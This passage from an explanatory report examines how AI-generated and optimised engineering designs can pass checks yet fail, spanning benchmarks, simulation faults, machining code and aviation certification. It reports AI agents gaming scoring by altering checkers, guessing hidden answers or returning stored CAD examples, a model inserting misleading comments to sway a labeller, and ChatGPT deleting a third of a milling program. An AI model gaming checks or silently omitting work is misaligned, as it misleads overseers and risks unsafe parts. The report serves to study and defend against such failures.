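| Parametric CAD | 29.6 | 43.2 | 50.4 |

Choosing the attempt that did best on the provided cases captured, on average, 71% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have given. The advantage also held on new aircraft flights and buildings that the researchers generated afterwards. The exception was Gemini 4 Argon on the CAD tasks, where its best attempt on the provided cases did no better on the hidden cases than a randomly chosen attempt. The method therefore fails when an agent has fitted its work closely to the provided cases.

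One long attempt works better than many short ones. In a test on five tasks covering all the domains, the researchers ran an agent either once at full length or twice at half length, and kept the half-length run that scored better on the provided cases. On the hidden cases, the full-length run scored 5.7 points higher than the one they kept, and 7 to 8 points higher for the buildings and the aircraft. Even the half-length run with the better score on the hidden cases was 3.4 points below the full-length run.

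The stated deadline also affects how carefully an agent works. When the researchers told Claude Opus 5.5 that it had eight hours for the aircraft instead of four, it scored 14.3 points higher, although most of the eight-hour runs finished within four hours. With the shorter deadline, it used up its twelve practice flights sooner and stopped soon after the last one. Some agents instead kept revising the aircraft after their best version and submitted a worse one. It is therefore worth saving every version with its test results and comparing them at the end.

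### Attempts to get the score without doing the work

An agent can also cheat to get a good test score. Cole and colleagues had language models read all 2,912 runs in the benchmark, and checked by hand every finding they counted. They found attempts to exploit the scoring in 38 runs (1.3%). Some agents tried to alter the checking software, and GPT-6.1 Sol tried to reconstruct hidden answers by guessing the numbers used to generate them. Neither approach raised a score, because the scoring program ran separately with its own clean copy of the checks.

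Ten of the 38 runs were in the parametric CAD task, which required software that could rebuild unfamiliar parts from drawings. In these runs, Inkling, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon instead submitted programs that looked up the name of the part family and returned a stored public example, or a shape cut from one.

Such a program can output a clean, valid solid that has little to do with the drawing. The benchmark limited the reward by setting the baseline at the score for copying a public example. Six of the ten runs still earned some raw reward, and three of those scored between 3 and 21 points above the baseline before the researchers set their scores to zero. Cole and colleagues call these ten the least clear-cut cases because the examples were public and the agents were allowed to reuse public code.

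The low rate is encouraging, but it counts only what the reviewers could recognise in the agents' commands. A company that lets an agent check its own CAD work can copy the benchmark's main defences. It can keep the final cases and the checking software where the agent cannot access them, and test the agent on parts for which there is no stored example to return.

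## When have designs met the metric and defeated the purpose?

A design can score very well and still be useless, even if no agent tried to cheat. It helps to sort these cases by what needs fixing: the list of requirements, the simulator, the test conditions or the measure of success. These categories overlap. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, that researchers can often fix the same fault by changing either the score or the simulated world.

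### Missing requirements

Mark Drela designed the central airfoil of the human-powered aircraft Daedalus in 1987, without an optimiser. *Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization* (Drela, 1998) describes how he later gave the same job to an optimiser. He asked for the lowest drag at a single lift coefficient, 1.25. The lift coefficient expresses how much lift a wing produces for its size and speed. His first attempt put no limits on the shape, and the airfoil became too thin to build. After several more attempts, he settled on fixed values for the thickness at the two spars, the angles of the leading and trailing edges, and the wing's twisting moment.

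With 40 free shape parameters, drag fell by about 16% according to the paper's printed figures (its text gives 13%). Drela then calculated the drag at other lift coefficients and found that the improvement had shrunk to a tiny range around 1.25. For practical purposes, the airfoil was worse than the original.

The reason was a small bump that the optimiser had added to the wing's surface. At the low speed of a human-powered aircraft, air flowing over the wing separates from the surface, becomes turbulent and reattaches further back. The pocket of slow air underneath, called a separation bubble, adds drag. The bump filled the bubble, but the bubble moves when the lift changes, so at any other lift coefficient the bump was in the wrong place.

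Drela next minimised a weighted average of the drag at two lift coefficients, and the resulting airfoil had two bumps. Using six lift coefficients produced six bumps. The six-bump airfoil was slightly better than the original over part of its range, but its drag still rose between the six sampled points. Drela concluded that the number of flight conditions has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of free shape parameters. This requires a lot of computation, because every extra condition needs its own flow calculation.

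Sharpe and Hansman used NeuralFoil to optimise an airfoil for the Daedalus aircraft, and the result had a slight hollow in its underside, about 15% of the way back from the leading edge. Their XFoil version had the same hollow. Workers covered the real wing with a thin plastic film and shrank it tight. On the optimised shapes, the film would have lifted off the ribs at the hollow and formed a bubble. The optimisation problem didn't include the covering, so the drag calculation would have missed this even with a perfect set of flight conditions. Sharpe and Hansman found the hollow by comparing the optimised airfoils with Drela's flatter one.

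Adding the missing requirement can also take several attempts. In his second example, Drela optimised an existing airfoil of a kind suited to jet transports, with a limit on its thickness at one point. Drag fell by 40% and the thickness at that point stayed the same, but the airfoil became thinner on either side, where a jet's wide spar box has to fit. He replaced the limit with one on the average bending strain across the whole box. This restored the thickness, but the new design had a deep hollow in its underside in front of the box.

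*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) collects 32 anecdotes about evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly make random changes to a population of designs and keep those with the best scores. In one, an algorithm designed a lens system that met every formal requirement and performed twice as well as earlier solutions, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. The requirements did not limit thickness. A similar omission led GPT-6 Astra to design mechanisms with unconnected parts.

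The engineer should therefore analyse an optimised design under conditions the optimiser didn't use, including ones between and slightly beyond those it did. For a bracket optimised for a vertical and a sideways load, that means trying diagonal loads too. Someone who will build or install the part should also look at it, because more analysis of the same kind would not have revealed the problem with the film.

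### Stiff struts that buckle

The standard topology optimisation formula leaves out buckling. Because Ku = f, the compliance that it minimises can also be written as:

c = fᵀK⁻¹f

Reversing every force, from f to −f, gives the same c. The algorithm therefore produces the same layout whether a load pulls on a strut or pushes on it, even though only pushing can make a thin strut buckle.

Suppose an optimised aluminium bracket contains a strut 100 mm long and 3 mm square, which carries 500 N in compression. The stress is 500/9, or about 56 MPa, far below the limit of 184 MPa, and the strut shortens by only 0.08 mm. If its ends can pivot, however, the formula used for the off-road frame's tubes gives a buckling load of:

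π²EI/L² = π² × 70,000 × 6.75 / 100² ≈ 466 N

Suppose the strut is instead a strip 9 mm wide and 1 mm thick. It has the same cross-sectional area as the square strut, so its weight, stress and stiffness along its length are unchanged, but it buckles at about 52 N. Rigid joints at both ends could raise either strut's buckling load up to fourfold, which might be enough to keep the square strut from buckling, but not the strip.

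Refining the mesh doesn't help, because an ordinary stress calculation leaves out buckling however fine the mesh is. The engineer has to run a separate buckling analysis, which solves:

(K + λG)φ = 0

Here G describes how the stress in the part changes its stiffness, φ is the shape the part buckles into, and the smallest positive λ is the buckling load factor. The engineer can check that this factor is at least, say, 1.5, or make that a constraint during the optimisation. The constraint needs care, because almost-empty elements can appear to buckle even though there will be no metal there.

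### Errors in the simulation

Early topology optimisation often produced regions where solid and empty elements alternated like the squares of a chessboard. The pattern came from an error in the FEA. In the simplest two-dimensional version, each square element connects to its neighbours only at its four corners, so the software passes force between two solid squares that touch at a corner. Real metal couldn't pass any force there, because this is the non-manifold joint from the geometry checks.

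This false stiffness makes the checkerboard appear half as stiff as solid metal. When the whole pattern stretches evenly, the two solid squares at each corner pull on it equally in opposite directions, so every corner is already in balance, and half the area carries the same stress as it would in a solid sheet. For a real sheet that is half empty and equally stiff in all directions, the theoretical maximum is a quarter of the stiffness of solid metal. A uniform region of half-dense elements gets only an eighth under the usual ρ³ rule, so the checkerboard looked like a much better use of the same amount of material.

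Engineers could see this fault in the pictures. A finer mesh only produces a finer checkerboard, so the usual remedy is a filter, which replaces each element's density with a weighted average of the densities in and around it. If the weights fall steadily to zero at a distance of 1.5 elements, the solid elements in a checkerboard get a density of about 0.48 and the empty ones about 0.52. Both then have roughly an eighth of the stiffness of solid metal, so the pattern loses its advantage.

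Errors in simulated time can also create free energy. According to Lehman and colleagues, the computer scientist Karl Sims evolved simulated swimming creatures, and some reached impossible speeds by twitching small body parts. His simulator used Euler's method, which calculates each new position and speed from the previous ones. For a weight bouncing on a spring, with angular frequency ω and time steps of length Δt, each step multiplies the energy by:

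1 + (ωΔt)²

If ωΔt is 0.1, the energy grows by 1% per step. After 100 steps the weight has 2.7 times its original energy, although nothing has pushed it. Faster motion means a larger ω, so rapid twitching gains the most energy. Halving the time step and rerunning the simulation is a good test. The energy would then grow by a factor of only 1.65 over the same period, and a change that large shows that the first result was wrong.

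In 1997, Robert Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm to develop control software for the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. The score rewarded low forces on the aircraft, cable and pilot. The algorithm produced nearly perfect solutions almost at once, even for heavy bombers, which made Feldt suspicious. He eventually found that the solutions applied forces too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero and the simulator scored it as a perfectly gentle landing.

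An energy check could have caught this. A 20,000 kg aircraft landing at 60 m/s has 36 million joules of kinetic energy. The brakes have to absorb most of it, and they can't absorb any without applying force.

Correcting one error may just expose the next. William Punch and a group of physicists used an algorithm to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and it put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their energy model, but the next results broke another physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

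Simulators can also mishandle contact between objects. Dharna and colleagues describe a game of hide-and-seek in which AI agents removed a ramp from the playing area by pushing it into a corner at an angle that forced it through the wall. A mechanism with catches or gears could pass a simulated test because of a similar error.

All these faults arose in simulations. Surrogate models can fail in the same way, as happened with the cars with drooping rear ends. To catch such faults, it is best to analyse the final design with different software or a finer time step, check that forces and energy balance, and then test a physical part. Adding load cases would not catch them, because the faulty calculation would apply to those cases too.

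### Designs that depend on their test surroundings

Testing real hardware removes simulation errors but can introduce a new problem. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose internal connections software can change. The circuit had to distinguish a high-frequency signal from a lower-frequency one. Thompson scored every candidate by loading it onto the real chip and measuring its output.

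After 5,000 generations, the best circuit distinguished the signals perfectly. But Lehman and colleagues report that it worked only at the laboratory's temperature and relied on manufacturing quirks of that one chip. Thompson expected no effect when he switched off parts unconnected to the rest of the circuit, but the circuit performed worse. Those parts apparently influenced the others through electromagnetic effects that a human designer would not have used.

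In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady repeating signal, without the capacitors that normally set its timing. According to Dharna and colleagues, the score rewarded any measurable output, a frequency close to 25,000 cycles per second, and a steady rhythm. One circuit got an almost perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly.

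The circuit was a radio receiver. Its printed tracks acted as an antenna, and it amplified radio signals from nearby computers. It would have had nothing to amplify in a room without them. The scoring system sampled the output for only 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles at the target frequency, and the signals could look stable for that long.

Both were physical laboratory experiments, so a more accurate simulator would not have helped. The remedy is to vary everything that the final product shouldn't depend on. An engineer could test the circuit on several chips, at different temperatures, in a shielded room and for much longer than 2 milliseconds. A bracket might pass because the test rig's thick steel plate holds it more firmly than a real wall would. Testing three copies on the same rig would reveal variation between the copies but not this problem.

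The variation also has to be hard to predict. In an experiment by Charles Ofria that Lehman and colleagues describe, software removed any digital organism that copied itself faster than its parent in a separate test environment. The test always used the same inputs, so the organisms evolved to stop copying themselves when those inputs appeared. Randomising the inputs helped but didn't solve the problem, because some organisms then used their speed-boosting behaviour only part of the time and so had a chance of passing. Ofria finally tracked copying rates in the main environment instead. The OWE-Bench programs that returned stored examples in place of rebuilt parts exploited familiar test cases more directly.

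### Checks that measure appearance

A design can look convincing in images and still do nothing useful. In a simulated experiment from 2017, human reviewers watched video clips of a robot claw, all from one camera angle, and chose the ones where it seemed closest to grasping an object. The robot learned to place its claw between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. Dharna and colleagues report that the researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

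For CAD, the best evidence comes from *CAD-bench* (2026), which has 17 tasks ranging from a plain cube to gearboxes. The model receives exact written requirements and submits either a CAD program or a STEP file. Software then measures the features the part needs to work, including, for a small M3 screw, the depth of the socket, the distance between threads and whether they spiral the right way. For a gearbox, a simulation turns the gears and checks that they transmit the required motion.

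The results below come from 32 runs with AI agents in April 2026, each with one attempt per task. Most runs used GPT-5.4 or its smaller version.

| Task | Produced a solid | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Flange | 31 of 32 | 91% |
| M3 screw | 28 | 51% |
| Single gear | 27 | 35% |
| Simple gearbox | 27 | 32% |
| Compound gearbox | 23 | 14% |
| Matching bolt and nut | 30 | 7% |
| Right-angle gearbox | 31 | 4% |

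Almost every agent produced a right-angle gearbox that software could open and display, but hardly any worked. Newer AI models are probably better, judging by the FunCADBench results.

*CAD-bench* includes deliberately faulty parts to test its scoring. A rigid bar between the two axles of a gearbox builds without errors and has roughly the right overall size, but it scores zero because it can't transmit motion. A flange without its four bolt holes scores 34% on a general geometry comparison and 18% on the full test.

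Some of the scores are still too high. A flange whose bolt circle is 1 mm too small gets 80%, but it would not fit if its bolts had only 0.5 mm of clearance, as the bracket's do. A bolt and nut with no threads get 41%, although they couldn't hold anything together.

The agents averaged only 7% on that task, so missing threads can't be the whole explanation. Wrong positions may account for some of the difference, since a perfect cube in the wrong place scores zero. The low averages therefore don't measure how many parts would have worked if someone had moved them.

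The remedy for an appearance check is to test the function directly, by screwing the nut onto the bolt or turning the input shaft to see whether the output shaft turns. A simulation can do this cheaply, but it may have its own errors. An AI judge should also examine the part itself rather than rely on the designing agent's description. *AI Finds A Way* describes another case, in which one language model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills they required. The first model added comments listing skills the code didn't need, and the second copied them into its labels. The researchers solved this by showing the second model only the code.

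### Failures in service

The airfoils, the lens, the swimming creatures and the gearboxes existed only in software. The two circuits were real, but they were laboratory experiments that nobody relied on. These cases are good evidence of how a design can score well and still fail its purpose, but they can't show how often generated parts fail in use.

The collections can't show how often this happens in simulation either. Lehman and colleagues think a mismatch between the score and the goal is probably the most common surprise in their field. But Lehman's and Dharna's teams both chose cases for being surprising, and nobody counted the projects in which nothing odd happened. Many cases also go unpublished. Of the 26 anecdotes in *AI Finds A Way*, 16 had never been formally documented before.

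Under-reporting could hide more failures of commercial parts. A company that finds a buckled strut in its own test can fix the design without telling anyone. If the part breaks in service, investigators may record the material, the load and the crack but not whether an optimiser produced the shape. They would need the design files and the original list of load cases to tell a missing requirement from a manufacturing defect. For instance, a 3D-printed plastic elbow on a Cozy light aircraft failed because of its material, not because of a generated shape. A low number of reported failures would therefore be weak evidence that generated designs are safe, especially without a count of how many are in use.

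### Don't human engineers forget things too?

Engineers also overlook requirements, and in most of the cases above a person wrote the incomplete requirements or the faulty simulator. It is unclear whether engineers or AI systems overlook more. A fair comparison would give both the same incomplete brief, then test their designs under the loads that the brief left out. The anecdotes above don't include such a test, and *CAD-bench* scores models against reference designs and measurements, not against engineers working from the same prompts.

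There is better evidence that an optimiser makes the same omission more harmful. Drela's first problem did not require good performance at other lift coefficients. He solved it with 5, 10, 20 and 40 free shape parameters, keeping the same incomplete specification and changing only how freely the optimiser could alter the shape. As the number of parameters rose, drag at the chosen point fell, but the range over which the airfoil beat the original narrowed.

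A human designer may also allow for requirements that nobody has put into numbers. Drela (1988) explained in *Low-Reynolds-Number Airfoil Design for the M.I.T. Daedalus Prototype* that he had made the wing's leading edge blunter than usual, because the foam was hard to shape accurately and a blunt edge would tolerate dirt better. He expected this to add about 3% to the airfoil's drag. An optimiser set only to minimise drag would have removed that allowance. Despite his experience, the plastic skin, which was only about 0.013 mm thick, visibly sagged or bulged between the ribs of the finished wing.

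Unfamiliar shapes sometimes make a metric's omissions easier to notice. When an evolutionary algorithm produced high-scoring maps of underground rock, an expert immediately rejected them because they showed chaotic piles that no geologist would expect. A lens design 20 metres thick is just as obviously wrong.

Other faults are almost invisible. Drela optimised the jet airfoil for four speeds, and its upper surface looked smooth, but a plot of the pressure waves in the air above it revealed small bumps, one for each speed.

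Topology-optimised parts may be the hardest to judge by eye, because reviewers expect them to look strange and may not question a shape that would seem odd in a conventional bracket, such as a thin, twisted strut. A reviewer can instead ask which load case each strut is meant to carry, then remove that strut from the model and rerun the analysis. If the results barely change, the strut may be unnecessary, or the load it should carry may be missing from the list of load cases.

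## Does the manufactured part match the design that was checked?

Once a design has passed its checks, a workshop has to turn the file into metal or plastic. This takes several steps, and each can change the part:

| Step | Error it can add | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion to triangles | Curved surfaces become flat facets | Calculate the largest gap |
| Slicing or toolpath planning | Thin features vanish, or the cutter removes metal that should stay | Simulate the machine code |
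| Machine code | Wrong tool length, or a fast move into solid metal | Simulate it, then run it above the workpiece |
| Printing | Warping, internal pores, rough patches left by supports | 3D scan and X-rays |
| Heat treatment | Wrong strength, more warping | Hardness and tensile tests |
| Final machining | Holes misplaced relative to the rest of the part | Measure from the datums |
| Surface finishing | Thin features become thinner | Measure again |

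### From curves to triangles

When software replaces a circle of radius r with n equal flat facets, the largest gap between a facet and the true curve is the chord height:

h = r(1 − cos(π/n))

With 24 facets, the bracket's 5.5 mm holes have a chord height of 2.75 × (1 − cos 7.5°), or about 0.024 mm. The bolts have 0.25 mm of room on each side, so this error is harmless here, though it could spoil a press fit.

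Doubling the number of facets cuts the gap to about a quarter. PADT's *STL File Tolerance* (2012), a short guide from an engineering company, shows a 2-inch hole exported at four chord heights and suggests 0.001 inch as a starting point. By the formula, the hole needs 71 facets at that chord height and seven at 0.1 inch.

Setting the chord height is better than setting the number of facets, because with a fixed number of facets the gap between the facets and the true curve grows with the radius. On a duct 500 mm across, 24 facets would leave a gap of 2.1 mm.

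### Errors in slicing

A slicer would cut the 8 mm bracket into 40 layers of 0.2 mm and fill each layer with lines of material. A valid solid can still print wrongly. For instance, a 0.3 mm rib may disappear if the printer's nozzle lays lines 0.4 mm wide.

*Formalizing Linear Motion G-Code for Invariant Checking and Differential Testing* (He, Nandi and Pai, 2025) describes a program that looks for slicing errors before a model is printed. The program slices each model as drawn and again after rotating it by 90°, then turns the second result back and compares the two. A sound model should give nearly the same shape both times. The program located the faulty region in all 50 test models, which users had reported as slicing wrongly. Of these, 33 weren't watertight, 12 had features that were too small, and 5 had triangles facing the wrong way, which can make a slicer fill in a hole. The program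 would miss an error that looks the same in every orientation, such as a wrong unit.

The choice of slicer also matters. Two popular slicers gave different results for 40 of 52 problem models. Repair software was unreliable too. On 37 models with no known fix, MeshLab fully repaired 2 and added new slicing defects to 4, while Meshmixer repaired 3 and added defects to 11. He et al. chose the models because they caused trouble, so these rates don't apply to ordinary parts. But anyone who repairs a mesh after the design has passed its checks should check the repaired mesh.

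### Rules for what a workshop can make

Software can screen a design for some manufacturing problems. It checks wall thickness by measuring from many points on the surface straight through the material to the other side. It checks overhangs by calculating the angle of every downward-facing triangle in the surface mesh, because many metal printers need temporary supports under surfaces less than about 45° from horizontal.

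Tool access is harder to check, because a cutter can't always reach a surface that is visible from above. *MillBill* (2026), which describes an AI agent that plans milling, uses this rule:

H − z ≤ L

Here z is the height of the point to be cut, H is the height of the tallest part of the workpiece under the tool holder, and L is the usable length of the cutter. Suppose a pocket is 60 mm deep and 20 mm wide. The holder in the study is 40 mm across, so it can't enter the pocket, and a cutter that sticks out only 50 mm from the holder can't reach the floor. Turning the workpiece over may solve the problem. In the study, 90 of the 100 test parts needed cutting from more than one side.

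These rules miss many problems. A wall 1 mm thick meets a 1 mm minimum thickness whether it is 5 mm or 100 mm tall, but the taller wall may bend away from the cutter. An overhang inside a closed cavity may print well, but with supports that nobody can remove afterwards. A topology-optimised bracket may have no flat, parallel faces for a vice to grip, so the machinist has to add temporary tabs and cut them off at the end.

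### Language models that write machine code

Early results were mixed. *Large language models for G-code generation in CNC machining* (Šket, Potočnik and colleagues, 2025) tested two models' code for only one simple part, a block that needed its top milled and five holes made in it. GPT-3.5's code drove the tool into the workpiece, cut arcs in the wrong direction and left areas uncut. GPT-4o's code produced the right part in simulation. GPT-4o also found all three errors that the researchers had planted in another program, including a spindle speed 100 times too high.

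In *CNC Milling Optimization via Intelligent Algorithms* (2026), researchers in Romania gave ChatGPT a working program and asked it to improve the surface finish and shorten the cycle time. They cut parts with both versions on a real machine. The cycle time fell from 2.39 to 1.45 minutes and the average roughness from 0.68 to 0.11 micrometres. But ChatGPT had deleted the 31% of the program that cut a pocket, so part of the time saving came from leaving out work. It had also removed the commands that account for each tool's length and return the tool to a safe position. The researchers had to step in to prevent a broken tool. An inspector who measured only cycle time and roughness would have approved the part despite the missing pocket.

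*MillBill* has better evidence on current models. Agents built on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were each given 100 parts to make, with the block of material and a list of tools for each part, and wrote the code to control the machine themselves. They had a budget of $2 per part and got no feedback on their programs. In the MillBill system, by contrast, a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, chooses the operations, tools and cutting settings, and conventional software calculates every movement.

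| System | Surface within 0.1 mm of the design | Surface cut too deep |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 agent | 83.0% | 4.76% |
| GPT-6 Astra agent | 94.3% | 1.50% |
| MillBill | 97.4% | 0.54% |
| MillBill without the language model | 97.0% | 0.77% |

The last row shows that most of the performance came from conventional software. When Qwen3.8-27B wrote the code itself, it averaged 7.9%, which is worse than leaving the block uncut.

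The agents that wrote their own code made most of their mistakes in converting coordinates after the workpiece had been turned on its side and in allowing for the size of the tool. Some added a pass to remove sharp edges, and that pass cut into the part. GPT-6 Astra usually did well, but on one part only 1.1% of the surface was within tolerance.

The comparison favours MillBill, which could revise its plan up to twice using feedback from the simulator that produced the scores. Its average after one attempt was 95.6%. With a stricter tolerance of 0.05 mm, GPT-6 Astra was slightly ahead, with 90.2% to MillBill's 89.3%.

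These percentages are shares of surface area, not of usable parts. The walls of the bracket's four holes make up only 3.7% of its surface, so a bracket with no holes would score about 96%.

### Simulating the toolpath

A toolpath simulation starts with a digital copy of the raw block, moves a digital cutter along every line of the program and removes whatever the cutter touches. MillBill's simulator then checks 600,000 points on the intended surface for leftover metal just outside each point and missing metal just inside. It treats fast positioning moves as cuts, so it can detect a tool that would hit solid metal at full speed.

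Collision-checking software models the tool holder, the clamps and the moving parts of the machine, and tests whether any of them overlap during the program. *Correct-by-Construction G-Code Generation* (2026) proposes proving mathematically that they don't, and sending any conflict back to the language model that wrote the code.

Checks on the text of the program are faster but weaker. *GLLM* (Abdelaal, Lokadjaja and Engert, 2025) checks for invalid commands, lines after the end of the program, fast moves while the tool is cutting, and sideways moves while a drill is in its hole. It then compares the tool's path with the intended one using the Hausdorff distance, the greatest distance from any point on one path to the nearest point on the other. The published method uses only the horizontal coordinates, so a pocket cut 2 mm too deep could match perfectly.

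The simulation's resolution also matters. *CNCGEN* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2026) scores learned toolpaths on a grid of 4 mm cubes. This may be fine enough to compare planning methods, but one of the bracket's holes would be less than one and a half cubes wide.

A simulation with a fine grid can still differ from the real cut. MillBill's simulation leaves out clamps, vibration, tool wear and tool bending, and it doesn't simulate threads. It also can't detect a mistake at the machine, such as an operator entering the wrong tool length. *Few-Shot VLM-Based G-Code and HMI Verification in CNC Machining* (2025) addresses part of this problem by having a vision-language model check the code together with the machine's control screen. Machinists usually run a new program in the air above the workpiece before cutting a trial part.

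### Language models that check printer code

In 3D printing, temperature and material flow matter as much as the printer's movements. *LLM-ADAM* (Eslaminia, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used 200 plastic parts from two desktop printers. Each part was either good or had one of four faults, such as warping or too little plastic. Language models had to predict each part's condition from the machine code, without pictures of the part.

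The best single model was right 59.5% of the time. Splitting the work raised this to 87.5%. One model extracted the settings from the code, another found the recommended ranges in the manuals, ordinary software calculated the differences, and a third model made the decision. The models were small and inexpensive, so stronger ones may do better.

Most of the remaining errors were false alarms. In a preliminary test, even the best versions accepted only 4 of 8 good files. If 5% of a workshop's files were faulty, and a checker caught all of them but also flagged half of the good ones, only about one alarm in ten would be real. Operators might start to ignore the alarms.

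### Heat treatment and finishing

A metal printer typically spreads a thin layer of powder, melts the pattern for that layer with a laser and repeats. Each layer shrinks as it cools and pulls on the layers below, leaving stresses that can warp the part. Workshops therefore often heat the part to relieve these stresses before cutting it off its base plate.

Heat treatment also affects strength. The 276 MPa yield strength assumed for the bracket is typical of aluminium alloy 6061 after a hardening treatment called T6. In its soft state, the alloy yields at about 55 MPa, which is less than the 62.5 MPa bending stress under the 500 N load. A bracket that missed its heat treatment could therefore have the correct dimensions and still start to bend permanently. A hardness test would detect the missed treatment in minutes.

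Printed metal is rough, so a workshop may smooth it with acid. If the acid removes 0.1 mm all round from a strut 1 mm in diameter, the strut's cross-sectional area shrinks by 36%. Its buckling load, which is proportional to the fourth power of the diameter, falls by 59%. The engineer should either analyse the strut at its finished diameter or have the workshop print it thicker.

Workshops often machine the bolt holes last, because printed holes are rarely accurate enough. If the part has warped, the holes may be correctly spaced but in the wrong place relative to the struts that carry the load.

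### Measuring and testing the finished part

In a first-article inspection, an inspector measures one of the first production parts against every dimension on the drawing and records the results. A pass shows that the process can make a correct part, but later parts still need sampling because tools wear and settings drift. The workshop normally repeats the affected measurements if it changes the design, the machine or the process.

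For precise dimensions, inspectors often use a coordinate measuring machine, which touches the part with a probe and records the position of each contact. Software fits a cylinder to the points from a hole and compares its axis with the design. If the axis is off by Δx and Δy, the position error is:

2√(Δx² + Δy²)

A hole that is 0.09 mm off in one direction and 0.06 mm off in the other has a position error of 0.216 mm, so it fails a position tolerance of 0.2 mm even though it is less than 0.1 mm off in each direction.

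Computed tomography (CT) can show internal features that a probe can't reach. It combines X-ray images taken from many directions into a 3D picture made of voxels, the 3D equivalent of pixels. If the detector is 2,000 pixels wide and has to cover the whole bracket, about 120 mm corner to corner, each voxel is 0.06 mm wide. A flaw usually has to span around three voxels to show up reliably, so the smallest detectable flaw would be about 0.18 mm wide. Larger parts need larger voxels, and thick metal can block too much of the X-ray beam.

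The workshop can check strength by printing witness coupons, which are small test bars made alongside the part, and pulling them until they break. This test works well for finding problems that affect the whole build, such as bad powder. It can miss a local flaw in the part, and a thick bar may cool differently from a thin strut and so have different properties.

Because inspection can't find everything, manufacturers also qualify the machine and the process. They show that the machine is correctly installed and calibrated, that it works across its permitted range of settings, and that it makes good parts repeatedly. They then keep the powder, laser settings, build orientation and heat treatment the same, and repeat some of the tests if any of these changes. The statistical design values used in aviation come from tests on a stable process. But qualifying a process with solid blocks doesn't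 show that it can make a lattice, because heat escapes differently through thin struts.

### Organic shapes and internal lattices

A plain bracket has flat faces to measure from, but a topology-optimised one may have only a few machined pads on a continuously curved surface, with few dimensions to put on a drawing. Inspectors usually scan such a part and use software to align the scan with the CAD model.

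The measured differences depend on how the scan is aligned with the design. A best-fit alignment minimizes the overall difference, so if the struts have shifted 0.4 mm relative to the bolt holes, the software may spread the error between them and make both look acceptable. Aligning the scan on the bolt holes shows where the struts will be once the part is installed.

Flaws are also harder to find. Ultrasonic inspection sends sound into the metal and detects the echoes, but rough, curved surfaces scatter the sound, and every strut produces echoes too. Inspectors can also apply a dye that seeps into surface cracks, but it collects in ordinary roughness as well and can't be seen inside a lattice. They often have to use CT scanning because these methods don't work well enough.

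A lattice also has many places where a flaw can occur. If each strut has a 0.1% chance of being defective, independently of the others, a lattice of 1,000 struts has a 63% chance of having at least one defective strut. Rejecting every imperfect lattice could therefore be very wasteful. The engineer can remove struts from the FEA model to see which losses the part can tolerate, but this only helps if the inspection can find missing or cracked struts. The European aviation regulator, EASA, is concerned about features that inspectors can't examine.

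### The air-intake elbow on a Cozy aircraft

On 18 March 2025, a Cozy Mk IV, a light aircraft that owners build from a kit, lost all engine power on final approach to Gloucestershire Airport. It landed short of the runway and hit an antenna array. The pilot had minor injuries, and the aircraft was destroyed. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB, 2026) found that a 3D-printed plastic elbow in the engine's air intake had softened in the heat and collapsed.

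A previous owner had bought the printed elbow at an airshow in the United States. He understood from the vendor that it was made of a carbon-fibre-filled plastic with a glass transition temperature of 105°C (the temperature above which it softens). The aircraft's plans called for glass fibre and an epoxy resin with a glass transition temperature of 84°C, so the printed elbow seemed safer. Investigators had two samples from the elbow tested, which showed glass transition temperatures of 52.8°C and 54.0°C.

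The printed elbow also lacked a short aluminium tube that the plans included at the air-filter end, where the tube would have given some support even in the heat. The owner had left the elbow off the parts list for a fuel system modification. The Light Aircraft Association approved that modification in 2022 without knowing about the elbow, so its engineers never assessed the part.

The AAIB report doesn't mention AI or say how the elbow was designed, so there is no evidence that the design was AI-generated. But the same mistake could make an AI-generated part fail. A simulation that used the vendor's figure would have repeated the error, as did the owner's comparison with the plans. Testing a small sample of the plastic would have revealed the error.

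The modified fuel system had passed its flight tests and run for 37 hours before the accident, so successful use was not good evidence that the elbow was safe either. AAIB investigators think extending the airbrake under the aircraft's belly may have drawn extra hot air over the elbow from around the exhaust. The Light Aircraft Association plans to send all its inspectors an alert about 3D-printed parts.

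## What must be shown before an AI-designed part can fly?

The Light Aircraft Association didn't review the Cozy's printed elbow because the elbow wasn't on the parts list it assessed. Airliners have a stricter system. Before a generated bracket can go on one, a company must show that the design meets the safety rules, and the factory must show that it made the bracket as designed.

Regulators call the approved description of an aircraft its type design. It includes the drawings and the specifications for materials and manufacturing processes, so a milled bracket and a printed bracket of the same shape count as different designs. When a regulator accepts that a type design meets the rules, it issues a type certificate. Putting an AI-generated bracket on an already certified aircraft changes the type design, and that change also needs approval.

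Companies need separate approvals for design and production:

| Approval | What its holder must do | Typical evidence for the bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Show that the design meets the rules | Stress analysis, strength tests, material specification |
| Production | Make every part match the approved design | Measurements, heat-treatment records, batch tests |

According to EASA's *Additive Manufacturing* (2025), a memorandum on 3D-printed parts, the design approval holder is also ultimately responsible for ensuring that the design properly accounts for the production methods. A company that buys an AI design generator therefore can't leave this job to its vendor.

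For each rule, the applicant proposes a means of compliance, which is the combination of analysis, test and inspection that will show the design meets the rule. The applicant lists these in a certification plan and agrees the plan with the regulator. Early agreement is best, because a regulator who rejects the plan after testing may require new tests.

### What the structural rules require

The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), certifies large aeroplanes under a set of rules called Part 25. EASA's equivalent, CS-25, uses mostly the same section numbers. Six sections matter most for a structural part:

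| Section | Subject | Question for the bracket |
|---|---|---|
| 25.305 | Strength | Can it carry the highest expected load, and 1.5 times that load? |
| 25.307 | Proof | Is analysis enough to show this, or does it need a test? |
| 25.571 | Fatigue and damage tolerance | If its failure could bring down the aircraft, will it last, even with a crack in it? |
| 25.603 | Materials | Does the metal meet an approved specification? |
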